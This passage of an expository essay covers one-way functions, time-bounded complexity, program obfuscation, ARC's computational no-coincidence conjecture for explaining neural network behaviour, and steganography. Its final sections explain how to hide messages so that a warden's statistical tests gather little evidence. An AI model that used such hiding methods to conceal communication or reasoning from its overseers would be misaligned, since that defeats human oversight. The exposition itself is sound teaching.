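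The proof uses any successful compressor as a test to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. Suppose a model assigns an n-bit string a probability of at least 2^(−(n − t)), so that it can encode the string in n − t bits and save t. Probabilities add up to one, so the model can do this for at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings, and n coin tosses give one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Checking whether the model saves t bits on a string is an efficient test, so the generator's output passes it with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ + ε(k). Adding up these bounds for every t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most 1 + nε(k) bits.

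The trivial model and the data, which it doesn't shorten, together take n + c bits, so the best model and the data encoded with it take at most that many. The data alone takes nearly n bits under any efficient model, which leaves only a constant number of bits for the model and so bounds the epiplexity.

The bounds are tighter when ε(k) is smaller. If the best test against the encrypted zeros had an advantage of one in a million, nε(k) would be eight bits. The known tests are far weaker. One uses the fact that a block cipher never turns two different numbers into the same block, so the file's 62,500 blocks are all different. Among 62,500 random blocks, the probability that at least two match is about 6 in 10³⁰. If no efficient test does better, nε(k) is about 5 × 10⁻²³ bits. But this estimate is based only on the attacks that people have found. The theorem assumes that G is secure and describes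 what happens as keys grow longer, so it doesn't prove that any particular cipher with a 256-bit key is secure.

The theorem also bears on whether agents add complexity. By Shannon's measure, running a fixed procedure on data can never increase the information in it, and by Kolmogorov's it can add no more than about the length of the procedure. Time-bounded entropy can grow by much more. Finzi and colleagues prove that a generator raises it by at least n − k − nε(k) − c bits. In the example, a kilobyte of code turns 256 bits of randomness into nearly 8,000,000 bits for an efficient observer without the key. Such growth requires a procedure that is hard to reverse, because when a short, fast program can undo it, total time-bounded information increases by at most about the length of that program.

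### Why a time limit on the program isn't enough

Kᵗ and time-bounded entropy both restrict computation, but they differ by a factor of about a thousand for the encrypted zeros. The shortest program for a file is chosen to fit that file, so it may contain the key, while a model's probabilities must be fixed before the key is drawn. Kᵗ limits only how long the program takes to run, not how long it takes to find.

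The difference also shows up in betting. Suppose a gambler bets on each bit of the file in turn at even odds. If she has the key, she can stake everything on every bit and double her money each time. Without it, no efficient strategy can be expected to make an appreciable profit. The rate at which an endless sequence carries information can therefore be measured either by the length of the shortest fast program that produces each stretch of it, or by how unfavourable the odds can become before every efficient gambler stops winning.

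The two rates are equal for every sequence when there is no time limit, and also when the limit is on memory instead of time. Hitchcock and Vinodchandran proved that under a polynomial time limit the betting rate is never the lower of the two, and asked whether the two are always equal. Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, prove that they aren't if one-way functions exist. The difference can be arbitrarily close to one bit per bit of the sequence, so a sequence can have a very short description for its length and still be almost impossible to predict. Their construction applies generators along the whole length of the sequence, drawing fresh randomness as it goes, so that no single short key lets a gambler predict all of it.

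They also prove a partial converse. If an efficient source that uses few random bits reliably produces sequences with such a gap, there are functions that are hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not for all.

### Spotting simple strings and breaking ciphers

Liu and Pass proved that recognising simple files disguised with a short key is as hard as breaking cryptography. One-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard on average". This means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm fails to compute Kᵗ(x) for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the n-bit strings x, once n is large enough. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) that is at least (1 + δ)n for some constant δ > 0. Soviet mathematicians were already studying the problem of computing Kᵗ in the 1960s.

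The word "mildly" matters because almost every string has a complexity close to its length, so guessing the length works well. For strings of 8,000,000 bits, the guess "8,000,000" is within about 23 bits of the truth for all but roughly one string in eight million. The only difficulty is in the rare strings that are simpler than they look. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that beat this guess even slightly could be used to break one-way functions.

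Half of the proof builds a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of random bits. It runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, then returns ℓ and the program's output. To invert the function on (ℓ, y), one must find a program of length ℓ that prints y within t steps. Anyone who could do this reliably could compute Kᵗ(y) by trying every ℓ and keeping the smallest that worked. So if Kᵗ is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert.

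The other half begins with a generator, whose outputs have low Kᵗ because the seed and the generator's code describe them. Strings of coin tosses almost always have high Kᵗ, so an algorithm that computed Kᵗ for every string would distinguish them from the generator's outputs. But an algorithm that is right for most strings might still be wrong for the generator's outputs, which are a tiny minority. Liu and Pass avoid this problem by using a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and keeps nearly all of the seed's entropy. It has so many outputs that an algorithm with few errors can't be wrong about most of them.

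By the theorem, a program that could reliably pick out simple objects that look random would break every cipher with a short key. If no such program is possible, the function that runs random programs is one-way, and agents can make such objects by building a cipher from it.

Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, combined earlier results to prove that one-way functions exist if and only if almost-optimal compression is hard on average for some samplable source. A source is samplable if an efficient program with access to coin tosses can draw from it, so this result, unlike the Liu–Pass theorem, applies to strings produced by any efficient process. Compression is almost optimal if it gives a program for x shorter than K(x) + c log² n bits, where K is Kolmogorov's original measure without a time limit. For a megabyte, log² n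 is about 526. Compression is hard on average if every efficient compressor misses this target more than one time in a hundred.

No compressor can come close to the optimum on a source that tosses a coin to decide whether to output n real coin tosses or the output of a generator with a seed of at most n^(1/3) bits. A compressor that did would break the generator, just as a perfect compressor would.

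Conversely, if one-way functions didn't exist, an efficient algorithm could estimate, for any samplable source, how likely the source was to produce a given string. For a typical string x, log₂ 1/(probability) is within a few multiples of log n of its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), so the algorithm would also estimate K(x). Bauwens and Zimand had already shown that an efficient compressor given an approximate value of K(x) can shrink x to almost K(x) bits. An outsider could therefore compress nearly anything an efficient agent produced to almost its minimum size, at least for infinitely many lengths. Agents could still make random or complicated things, but they couldn't reliably make something simple that outsiders would take for noise, unless those outsiders had less computing power than the definition allows.

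### What follows if no one-way function exists

All of these results assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is also unproved. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A computer can check a proposed inverse by running the function forwards, so if P = NP, every efficient function is easy to invert.

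A proof that P ≠ NP would show that some puzzles are hard, but that would not be enough, as The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) points out for Bitcoin. Cryptography needs a way to produce hard puzzles together with their solutions, and Russell Impagliazzo observed that such a method exists if and only if one-way functions do. The owner of the encrypted file made such a puzzle by starting from the key.

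The evidence for one-way functions is therefore the record of failed attempts to break the candidates. This evidence is fairly broad because the candidates come from different areas of mathematics. They include factoring, the discrete logarithm (a similar problem about powers in modular arithmetic), problems about lattices of points in many dimensions, and block ciphers, which designers assemble from simple operations. Leonid Levin also constructed a universal one-way function, which is one-way if any function is. Someone who doubts that one-way functions exist has to believe that every candidate can be broken, including those nobody has proposed yet.

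Rumours in late 2026 made part of this record look less secure. According to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson believes that OpenAI, Anthropic or both have unpublished results in cryptography. The rumours concern factoring, elliptic curves and a lattice problem called Ring-LWE. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of a fast factoring algorithm as of 25 November. If the rumours are true, the results would mostly affect public-key encryption, which relies on such problems. The file of zeros depends on a block cipher, and fast factoring has no known use in breaking one.

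Even a proof that P = NP might leave ciphers usable for a time. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha says in Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, that almost all cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice". The new algorithm might take n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but too slow to use. The P versus NP question could also stay open indefinitely. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, asks whether such conjectures need new axioms, and notes that nobody has shown them to be independent of the standard axioms.

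The one-time pad needs none of these assumptions. If one-way functions turned out not to exist, agents could still make messages unreadable with keys as long as the messages. But they could no longer do this with short keys, and they would no longer have simple objects that look random.

### The cost of trying every key

Without a better attack, an outsider who suspects that the file is encrypted zeros can search for the key. Each guess takes little computation to check, since encrypting the number 1 with the right key gives the first block of the file. Three blocks, or 384 bits, exceed the unicity distance, so they almost certainly rule out every wrong key. The rest of the file doesn't make the right key any easier to find.

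Physics sets a price on such a search. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases heat of at least

k_B T ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose that a machine erases only one bit for each key it tries. Real machines erase many thousands, and each erasure costs them far more than Landauer's minimum.

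For a 128-bit key, the search takes 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps and at least 9.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, or about 270 terawatt-hours, roughly the electricity Britain uses in a year. The energy alone would not rule out the search, although no real machine comes near this efficiency.

For a 256-bit key, the search takes 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ steps and at least 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun would need about 3 × 10²² years to radiate that much energy, far longer than it will last. Even if mass could be converted entirely into energy, the search would use up nearly two billion Suns, or about 17 million if the computer were cooled to the temperature of empty space, about 2.7 kelvin.

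Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. A computer that used only reversible steps, which discard nothing, could in principle search with much less energy, but it would still have to perform all the steps. *The Observer World* (2026), a preprint on cryptography and physical observers, estimates that any observer in the physical universe can perform at most 10¹²¹ operations, or about 2⁴⁰². By that estimate, enough operations are available to search all 256-bit keys, but not all 403-bit keys.

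The same bound gives the two kinds of entropy a physical meaning. Someone without the key who wants to wipe the encrypted file must erase 8,000,000 bits, which releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules of heat. The owner can regenerate the pad from the key and combine it with the file, which turns every bit back to zero. These steps can all be reversible, so in principle the owner need not release any heat. *Entropic measures of quantum information* describes recent work by Munson and colleagues on this trade-off between the complexity of a computation and the work needed to erase information.

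### Quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could invert the candidate one-way functions based on factoring and discrete logarithms, because Peter Shor's algorithm solves both problems in polynomial time. No comparable attack is known against well-designed block ciphers.

Lov Grover's algorithm, the general method for searching on a quantum computer, finds one key among N in about 0.8 × √N steps. Searching 2²⁵⁶ keys therefore takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, and searching 2¹²⁸ keys takes roughly 2⁶⁴. A quantum computer that ran a billion steps a second would need about 460 years to find a 128-bit key and more than 10²¹ years to find a 256-bit one. Extra machines help less than they do in an ordinary search because the steps must run in sequence, so a million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times sooner than one. Doubling the key length restores the original margin, which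 is one reason to use 256-bit keys.

Quantum mechanics may also give agents new ways to hide information. Physicists and cryptographers have defined weaker, quantum relatives of one-way functions, which might exist even if one-way functions don't. In one of these, the one-way puzzle, a quantum computer can efficiently produce a puzzle together with its answer, but nobody can efficiently find an answer from the puzzle alone. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) argues for a counterpart of the Liu–Pass theorem, that one-way puzzles exist if and only if it is hard on average to measure the time-bounded quantum complexity of strings that a quantum computer can produce.

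## Obfuscation and the hiding of how a program works

A one-way function can also hide a secret inside a program that anyone may read and run. Suppose a program opens a door when its input x is the password p. The obvious version contains the line "if x = p, open", so anyone who reads it learns the password. A safer version stores f(p) instead, where f is a one-way function, and opens the door if f(x) = f(p). If no two inputs of f share an output, both versions accept exactly the same inputs, but someone who reads the second finds only f(p) and has to invert f to recover the password.

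A one-way function f may still leak part of its input. It could reveal half the letters of the password p and remain hard to invert because of the other half. Proving that nothing leaks requires a stronger assumption. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, describe an analysis by Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai that replaces f with an idealised random function R, which everyone can query but nobody can inspect. R(p) is then useful only for checking guesses. The same method can hide a message that the program prints only when someone types the right password.

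Obfuscation can hide how a program works, but not what it does. Anyone can run the password checker on any input, and if the password is a four-digit PIN, they can find it within 10,000 attempts. The programmer can hope to hide only what someone could learn from reading the code but not from running it. Unlike a ciphertext, which is useless to an outsider, an obfuscated program is as usable to an outsider as it is to its author.

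### Virtual black boxes

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, turned this hope into a definition. An obfuscator O is a procedure that rewrites a program C as a new program O(C). The new program must compute the same function, and it may be larger than the original by at most a polynomial factor. It must also be a virtual black box, meaning that reading its text is no more useful than running it. Formally, for every efficient reader A there is an efficient simulator S such that

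| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1] | is negligible,

where S^C means that S never sees any text and can only run C on inputs of its choice. The reader answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the password begins with a vowel. A definition that let the reader output more would be impossible to satisfy for trivial reasons. The reader could simply print the text of O(C), and for a function that is hard to learn from examples, no simulator could produce a working program.

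Such an obfuscator would have many uses. Someone with a fast factoring method could sell a program that breaks certain ciphers without revealing the method. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who proposed public-key encryption in 1976, suggested that a user might create a public key by publishing a scrambled version of a secret-key encryption program.

### Why no general method works

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box. Their proof begins with two programs that share random secrets α and β, each of which could be, for example, 128 bits long.

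- C outputs β if its input is α, and 128 zeros otherwise.
- D takes the text of a program as its input, runs that program on α for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the texts of both programs, however scrambled, can run D on the text of C. D outputs 1, because the scrambled programs still compute the same functions as the originals. She doesn't have to understand either text.

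To someone who can only run the programs, C is indistinguishable from a program Z that outputs zeros for every input. C returns zeros unless she happens to try α, which has a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ on each attempt. D returns 0 unless she gives it a program that turns α into β, and she can't write one without knowing the secrets or use C itself without its text. A reader who has the texts can easily tell C from Z by giving them to D, which almost certainly outputs 0 for Z. No simulator can therefore match that reader on both C and Z.

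Joining C and D, with an added input bit that selects which of them to run, gives a single program that nobody can obfuscate. The reader then runs the joint program on its own text. This works for programs that accept inputs of any length. A circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, accepts only inputs of a fixed length, and its own obfuscated text may be too long to fit. Barak and colleagues solve this with a further construction that requires one-way functions. In outline, D supplies the bits of α in encrypted form and computes one gate at a time on encrypted bits, so the reader can work through C's circuit without seeing α. The result doesn't depend on whether one-way functions exist, because an efficient obfuscator would imply that they do.

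They also built programs whose entire source code a reader can efficiently reconstruct from any equivalent program. An obfuscator can't protect these programs even if it has unlimited time, or if it only has to hide one particular bit.

These programs are contrived, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorem doesn't rule out hiding the password in an ordinary password checker. But restricting an obfuscator to simple circuits wouldn't avoid the problem, because under common assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, the counterexample fits into circuits only a few layers deep. The proof also shows that, while a black box gives its user one output at a time, the text of a program, even heavily scrambled, always gives her a compact description of the whole function that she can pass to another program.

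### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, that their proof doesn't rule out. The obfuscator must still preserve a program's function and increase its size by at most a polynomial factor. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test may distinguish their obfuscated versions with more than a negligible advantage.

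Consider two circuits that take bits a and b:

- C₁ = (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)
- C₂ = (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)

Each has five gates, and both output 1 exactly when the bits differ.

| a | b | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Circuits C₁ and C₂ both check whether two input bits differ. C₁ lists the two cases in which they differ, while C₂ requires at least one 1 and at least one 0. If someone obfuscates one of the circuits, an efficient reader can't tell which approach the programmer used, though she can easily see what the circuit does by trying all four inputs. If two equivalent programs differ in size, the programmer can first pad the shorter one with instructions that do nothing.

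Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator that meets this definition is the best possible one, even though the definition doesn't name anything that the obfuscator must hide. Whatever a reader can learn from O(C₁), she could also learn from any equivalent program C₂ of the same size. She could obfuscate C₂ herself and read the result, which she couldn't distinguish from O(C₁). So O(C₁) reveals no more than the least revealing program of that size with the same function.

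The password checker shows why this is useful. Suppose the programmer takes the careless version, "if x = p, open", pads it to the size of the careful version, which contains f(p) instead of p, and obfuscates it. The password is random, and no two inputs of f share an output. A reader who could find p in the obfuscated text could also invert f, because given only f(p), she could write the careful version, obfuscate it, and look for p in the same way. Since f is hard to invert, the obfuscated careless version hides p too, even though the programmer never used f and need not know about it.

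### Obfuscation by simplification

One way to build an indistinguishability obfuscator is to replace each circuit with the smallest circuit that computes the same function, taking the first in alphabetical order if there are several. C₁ and C₂ both become the same four-gate circuit, such as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). This circuit is easy to read, but it depends only on the function, so even an observer with unlimited time can't tell whether it came from C₁ or C₂.

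Finding the smallest circuit is the difficult part. The known general methods have to compare a huge number of candidates, and comparing even two circuits with 100 input bits may mean trying 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find the smallest circuit, and indistinguishability obfuscation would be easy. In that case, one-way functions would not exist and every cipher with a short key could be broken, but this kind of obfuscation would still work.

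For some restricted kinds of program, simplification is already easy. An ordered binary decision diagram is a flowchart that reads its input bits in a fixed order. Goldwasser and Rothblum note that each function has a unique smallest diagram, which an efficient algorithm can find. If the programmer draws the password checker as such a diagram, its smallest form reveals the password. A reader can reduce any diagram for this function to that form, so even the best possible obfuscation does not protect the password.

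No such shortcut is known for general circuits, so their obfuscation has to rely on the observer's limited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that this is very probably unavoidable, even for formulas made of a list of simple conditions, such as "a or b or not c". Suppose an efficient obfuscator produced exactly the same distribution of outputs for any two equivalent formulas of the same size. Let φ be a formula that no assignment of its variables satisfies, and let ψ be a formula of the same size that is obviously unsatisfiable. Then some sequence of coin tosses for φ and some sequence for ψ must produce the same obfuscated text. Those two sequences prove that φ is unsatisfiable, because a satisfiable formula computes a different function from ψ and could never produce the same text.

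Every unsolvable formula would therefore have a short proof that it is unsolvable. This would mean that NP = coNP, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. Most researchers think this is false. Goldwasser and Rothblum extended the argument to obfuscators that allow a small difference between the two distributions, with a similarly implausible consequence. Programs in general are therefore unlikely to have a counterpart of the one-time pad, which protects messages even from an observer with unlimited computing power.

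### Assumptions and practical use

For more than a decade after 2001, nobody had a convincing candidate for a general indistinguishability obfuscator. A group of cryptographers proposed one in 2013, but it relied on new algebraic tools called multilinear maps, and other researchers soon broke several versions of these. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai then gave a construction in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) that relies on four assumptions cryptographers had already studied for other purposes:

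- An assumption related to the discrete logarithm holds in pairs of groups with a bilinear map, an operation that combines an element from each.
- Solving linear equations is hard when every equation contains a small error (learning with errors).
- Solving linear equations is also hard when only a small fraction of them contain errors, but those errors can be large (learning parity with noise, over a large field).
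- Some pseudorandom generator stretches its seed appreciably even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

The construction needs strong versions of these assumptions that hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. A large quantum computer could break the first with Shor's algorithm. The evidence for the construction's security is still much stronger than it was for earlier candidates, because a successful attack would have to break an assumption that cryptographers had reasons other than obfuscation to test.

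There is evidence that obfuscation is possible in principle. General-purpose constructions with provable security run in polynomial time, but that can be very long, and in 2025 they were still far too slow for everyday software. To protect commercial products, programmers instead use informal techniques, such as renaming variables and adding misleading instructions. Goldwasser and Rothblum observed in 2007 that many of these techniques have no provable security.

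### Simple functions with long texts

The text of an obfuscated program and the function it computes can differ greatly in description length. Suppose the source code is 1,000 bytes long, the obfuscator is 100,000 bytes long, and the obfuscated text fills a gigabyte. If the obfuscator generates its random choices from a 32-byte seed, the text can be reproduced exactly from the source, the obfuscator and the seed, which total about 101,000 bytes. If it uses truly random bits instead, the text may have a much higher Kolmogorov complexity. In both cases, the shortest program for the function is at most 1,000 bytes long.

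An obfuscated program's text has to run, so it may contain plenty of regular structure that gzip can compress, and it need not look like noise. The hard part for an outsider is finding a short program with the same behaviour. Suppose someone could efficiently shorten the obfuscated text to a simpler program. By the argument about the best possible obfuscation, they could do the same for every equivalent program of the padded source's size, by obfuscating it first.

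The most extreme case is a program that always outputs 0. Suppose it is padded to the size of a program that checks solutions to a puzzle, outputting 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else, and then obfuscated. Suppose also that an efficient test could recognise that the result always outputs 0, and that no program that sometimes outputs 1 could pass. Applying this test to an obfuscated version of the checking program would then determine whether the puzzle has a solution. If it has none, the checking program also always outputs 0, so its obfuscation passes just as the padded program's does. If it has one, the checking program sometimes outputs 1, so its obfuscation fails.

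So unless every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm, no efficient test can reliably recognise an obfuscated program that does nothing. The same reasoning produces a one-way function, which turns the obfuscator's coin tosses into an obfuscation of the padded program. Anyone who could invert this function could tell whether a text came from the program that does nothing, and therefore whether a puzzle has a solution. An indistinguishability obfuscator thus makes one-way functions possible if some NP problem is hard for every efficient randomised algorithm at all large sizes.

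### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The obfuscated do-nothing program outputs 0 on every input for a simple reason that an outsider can't find. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has asked whether remarkable behaviour in a circuit always has a reason of this sort. Eric Neyman stated the center's conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* in February 2025. The conjecture formalises the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

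The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, so no two inputs give the same output. The circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. It has the surprising property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 20, the circuit has 60 input bits, and 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these has about one chance in a million of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros. About a million of them should do so. The probability that none does is roughly

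(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 20 is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones.

According to the conjecture, there is an efficient program V, the verifier, that takes a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

1. If C has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
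2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice string serves as an explanation. The conjecture is that a short one exists and that V can check it quickly, not that anyone can find it. If someone obfuscates the bit-flipping circuit with a known obfuscator that outputs reversible circuits, the advice could consist of the original circuit and the obfuscator's coin tosses. V would repeat the obfuscation, confirm that it gives the same circuit, and quickly verify the property from the original. An outsider might never find this advice, which works much like a key, so this kind of obfuscation is compatible with the conjecture.

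V doesn't have to establish with certainty that the property holds. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ different endings then matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving n final zeros, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V may have to accept every circuit of this type, including those without the property. This is allowed because hardly any random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

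The conjecture requires V to reject only 99 per cent of random circuits. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which the researchers at the center also think is false.

### The case for the conjecture and the doubts

Counting suggests that, even with so many possible circuits, none is likely to have the property by luck. Neyman's recipe for a random circuit with n = 20 uses 400 layers of 20 gates, and about 231,000 bits are enough to specify one, so there are at most about 2²³¹'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits. If each had the property with the probability calculated above, about 2⁻¹'⁵¹³'⁰⁰⁰, the expected number of circuits with the property would be less than 2⁻¹'²⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰. On this estimate, a circuit with the property almost certainly has it because of some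 departure from randomness. Researchers at the center have also generated small circuits with the property, and report that the reason was always obvious from the circuit.

The estimate treats each circuit as a random function, although every circuit is a particular, fixed object. A more serious doubt, which the estimate leaves open, is whether a departure from randomness can always be described briefly enough for V to check. In a given formal system, some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and critics expect that some departures from randomness likewise have only astronomically long explanations. The usual reply is that V needs only some sign of structure that would be rare in a random circuit, not a proof. Experiments on small circuits provide little evidence on this point, since short explanations are easy to find for small circuits but may not exist for large ones.

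Informal notes titled *refuting NCP* suggest that the principle holds for compressible systems but not in general. One example is a random logical formula with so many conditions that it almost certainly has no solution, although standard proofs of this are usually exponentially long. The example shows that a typical mathematical fact can lack a short proof, but it isn't a counterexample, because it isn't surprising that such a formula has no solution. The conjecture therefore depends heavily on the difference between typical and outrageous facts.

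The conjecture may remain unresolved for a long time. Neyman expects that if it is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. If it is false, proving that would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows how to raise the figure of 99 per cent, given an extra assumption. Call a circuit an impostor if it lacks the property but V accepts it with some advice. An efficient translation turns any circuit C into a circuit C′ that lacks the property exactly when C is an impostor. The new verifier runs V on both circuits, with advice for each, and accepts only if both pass. A circuit that has the property still passes, because its translation has the property too. The extra assumption is that at least a fixed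 fraction δ of the impostors fail the second check. If δ were one half, ten rounds of this would reduce the share of impostors from one in a hundred to about one in 100,000.

Each round can make the advice much longer and the checking much slower, so the method doesn't produce a perfect verifier. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* suggests that the stronger version should make people somewhat less confident in the original, and its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the center, replied that the stronger version seemed plausible to him and that deriving it without the extra assumption would not greatly change his view. Another reply pointed out that sufficiently efficient amplification would eliminate every error and make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. The commenter took this as a reason to doubt that such amplification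 is possible.

The center cares about the conjecture because it hopes to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks, which perform far better than random ones. These explanations must exist, but humans need not be able to understand them. A later overview, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, accepts that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The center therefore proposes to observe training and record structure as it forms, much as the advice for an obfuscated circuit can consist of the original circuit and the coin tosses. The overview's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle describe the final network completely, but this description would be very slow to use. Good advice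 might therefore be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. The overview calls these ideas half-baked and says that the center doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

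## Steganography and the hiding of a message's existence

An encrypted drive or an obfuscated program usually shows that its owner has something to hide, so neither helps people who will be punished for having a secret at all. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, called their situation the prisoners' problem in a 1984 paper.

Two accomplices, whom later writers call Alice and Bob, are in separate cells and can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden suspects they are planning an escape. He delivers their messages only if he can read them in full and they seem harmless, and he allows the exchange because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners need to coordinate, so they accept these terms and have to hide the plan inside messages that look innocent.

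*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the problem to proposals for verifying a ban on nuclear tests, in which equipment in one country would report to another. The host country wanted to read every report to be sure the equipment sent nothing else, and the other country wanted to be sure the host had not forged the reports.

Encryption fails in the prison because ciphertext, unlike an ordinary letter, looks random, so a warden can spot it without being able to decrypt it. During the Second World War, postal censors crossed out long strings of digits for this reason, as Hopper, Langford and von Ahn recount in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). They also often deleted innocent-looking sentences at random.

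People have hidden messages physically since antiquity. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* retells Herodotus's story of the tyrant Histiaeus, who shaves a slave's head, tattoos a message on it and waits for the hair to grow back before sending him off. Such tricks stop working once the warden, the person checking for hidden messages, learns of them. Modern researchers therefore assume, as cryptographers do for ciphers, that the warden knows the method but not the key.

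### Relative entropy and the warden's evidence

Whether a message looks innocent depends on what innocent messages look like. The cover distribution is the probability distribution of the ordinary objects among which a hidden message must pass, such as the letters that prisoners normally write. The stegotext is the object that Alice actually sends, with the message inside. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that an object came from the cover distribution P_C or from the stegotext distribution P_S. He measures the difference between them by their relative entropy:

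D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

The logarithm is the number of bits of evidence that the object x gives for innocence, and the sum is the average of that number over innocent objects. Relative entropy is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose that Alice's ordinary messages are strings of 0s and 1s in which each symbol is independently a 1 with probability 0.6. She replaces them with ciphertext, whose bits are 1 half the time. Then

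D = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits a symbol.

Evidence from independent symbols adds up, so ten symbols give only about 0.3 bits, but 1,000 give about 29. The average is almost the same when the warden is looking at ciphertext, except that the evidence then points to guilt. A typical string of 1,000 ciphertext bits is roughly 2²⁹, or 500 million, times more probable if Alice is sending ciphertext than if she isn't. A warden who started with odds of a million to one against ciphertext should end with odds of about 500 to one in favour.

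In practice he only needs to count the 1s. An honest string of 1,000 symbols has about 600, and a string of ciphertext has about 500. If he accuses Alice whenever a string has fewer than 550, he will be wrong about fewer than one in a thousand honest strings and miss fewer than one in a thousand strings of ciphertext. He can conclude from a low count that the string didn't come from the usual source, but he can't read the message or rule out that Alice's habits have changed for some innocent reason.

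Alice can make herself much less conspicuous by sending less ciphertext. If she puts it in only about a tenth of the positions, chosen with a key she shares with Bob, each symbol is a 1 with probability 0.59, and the relative entropy falls to about 0.0003 bits a symbol, a hundredth of what it was. She can hide about 100 bits in 1,000 symbols while giving the warden only 0.3 bits of evidence. By a standard inequality, a warden willing to accuse one honest prisoner in ten would still miss more than half of the dishonest ones, whatever test he used.

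This protection weakens as Alice sends more, because the evidence accumulates. The relative entropy per symbol falls with the square of the share of altered symbols, so to keep the total evidence constant, she can hide only twice as many bits in a string four times as long.

### Hiding without changing the distribution

Cachin calls a system perfectly secure if the relative entropy between the cover and stegotext distributions is zero. The two distributions are then identical, so no statistical test can tell stegotext from cover better than guessing. This is the steganographic counterpart of Shannon's perfect secrecy.

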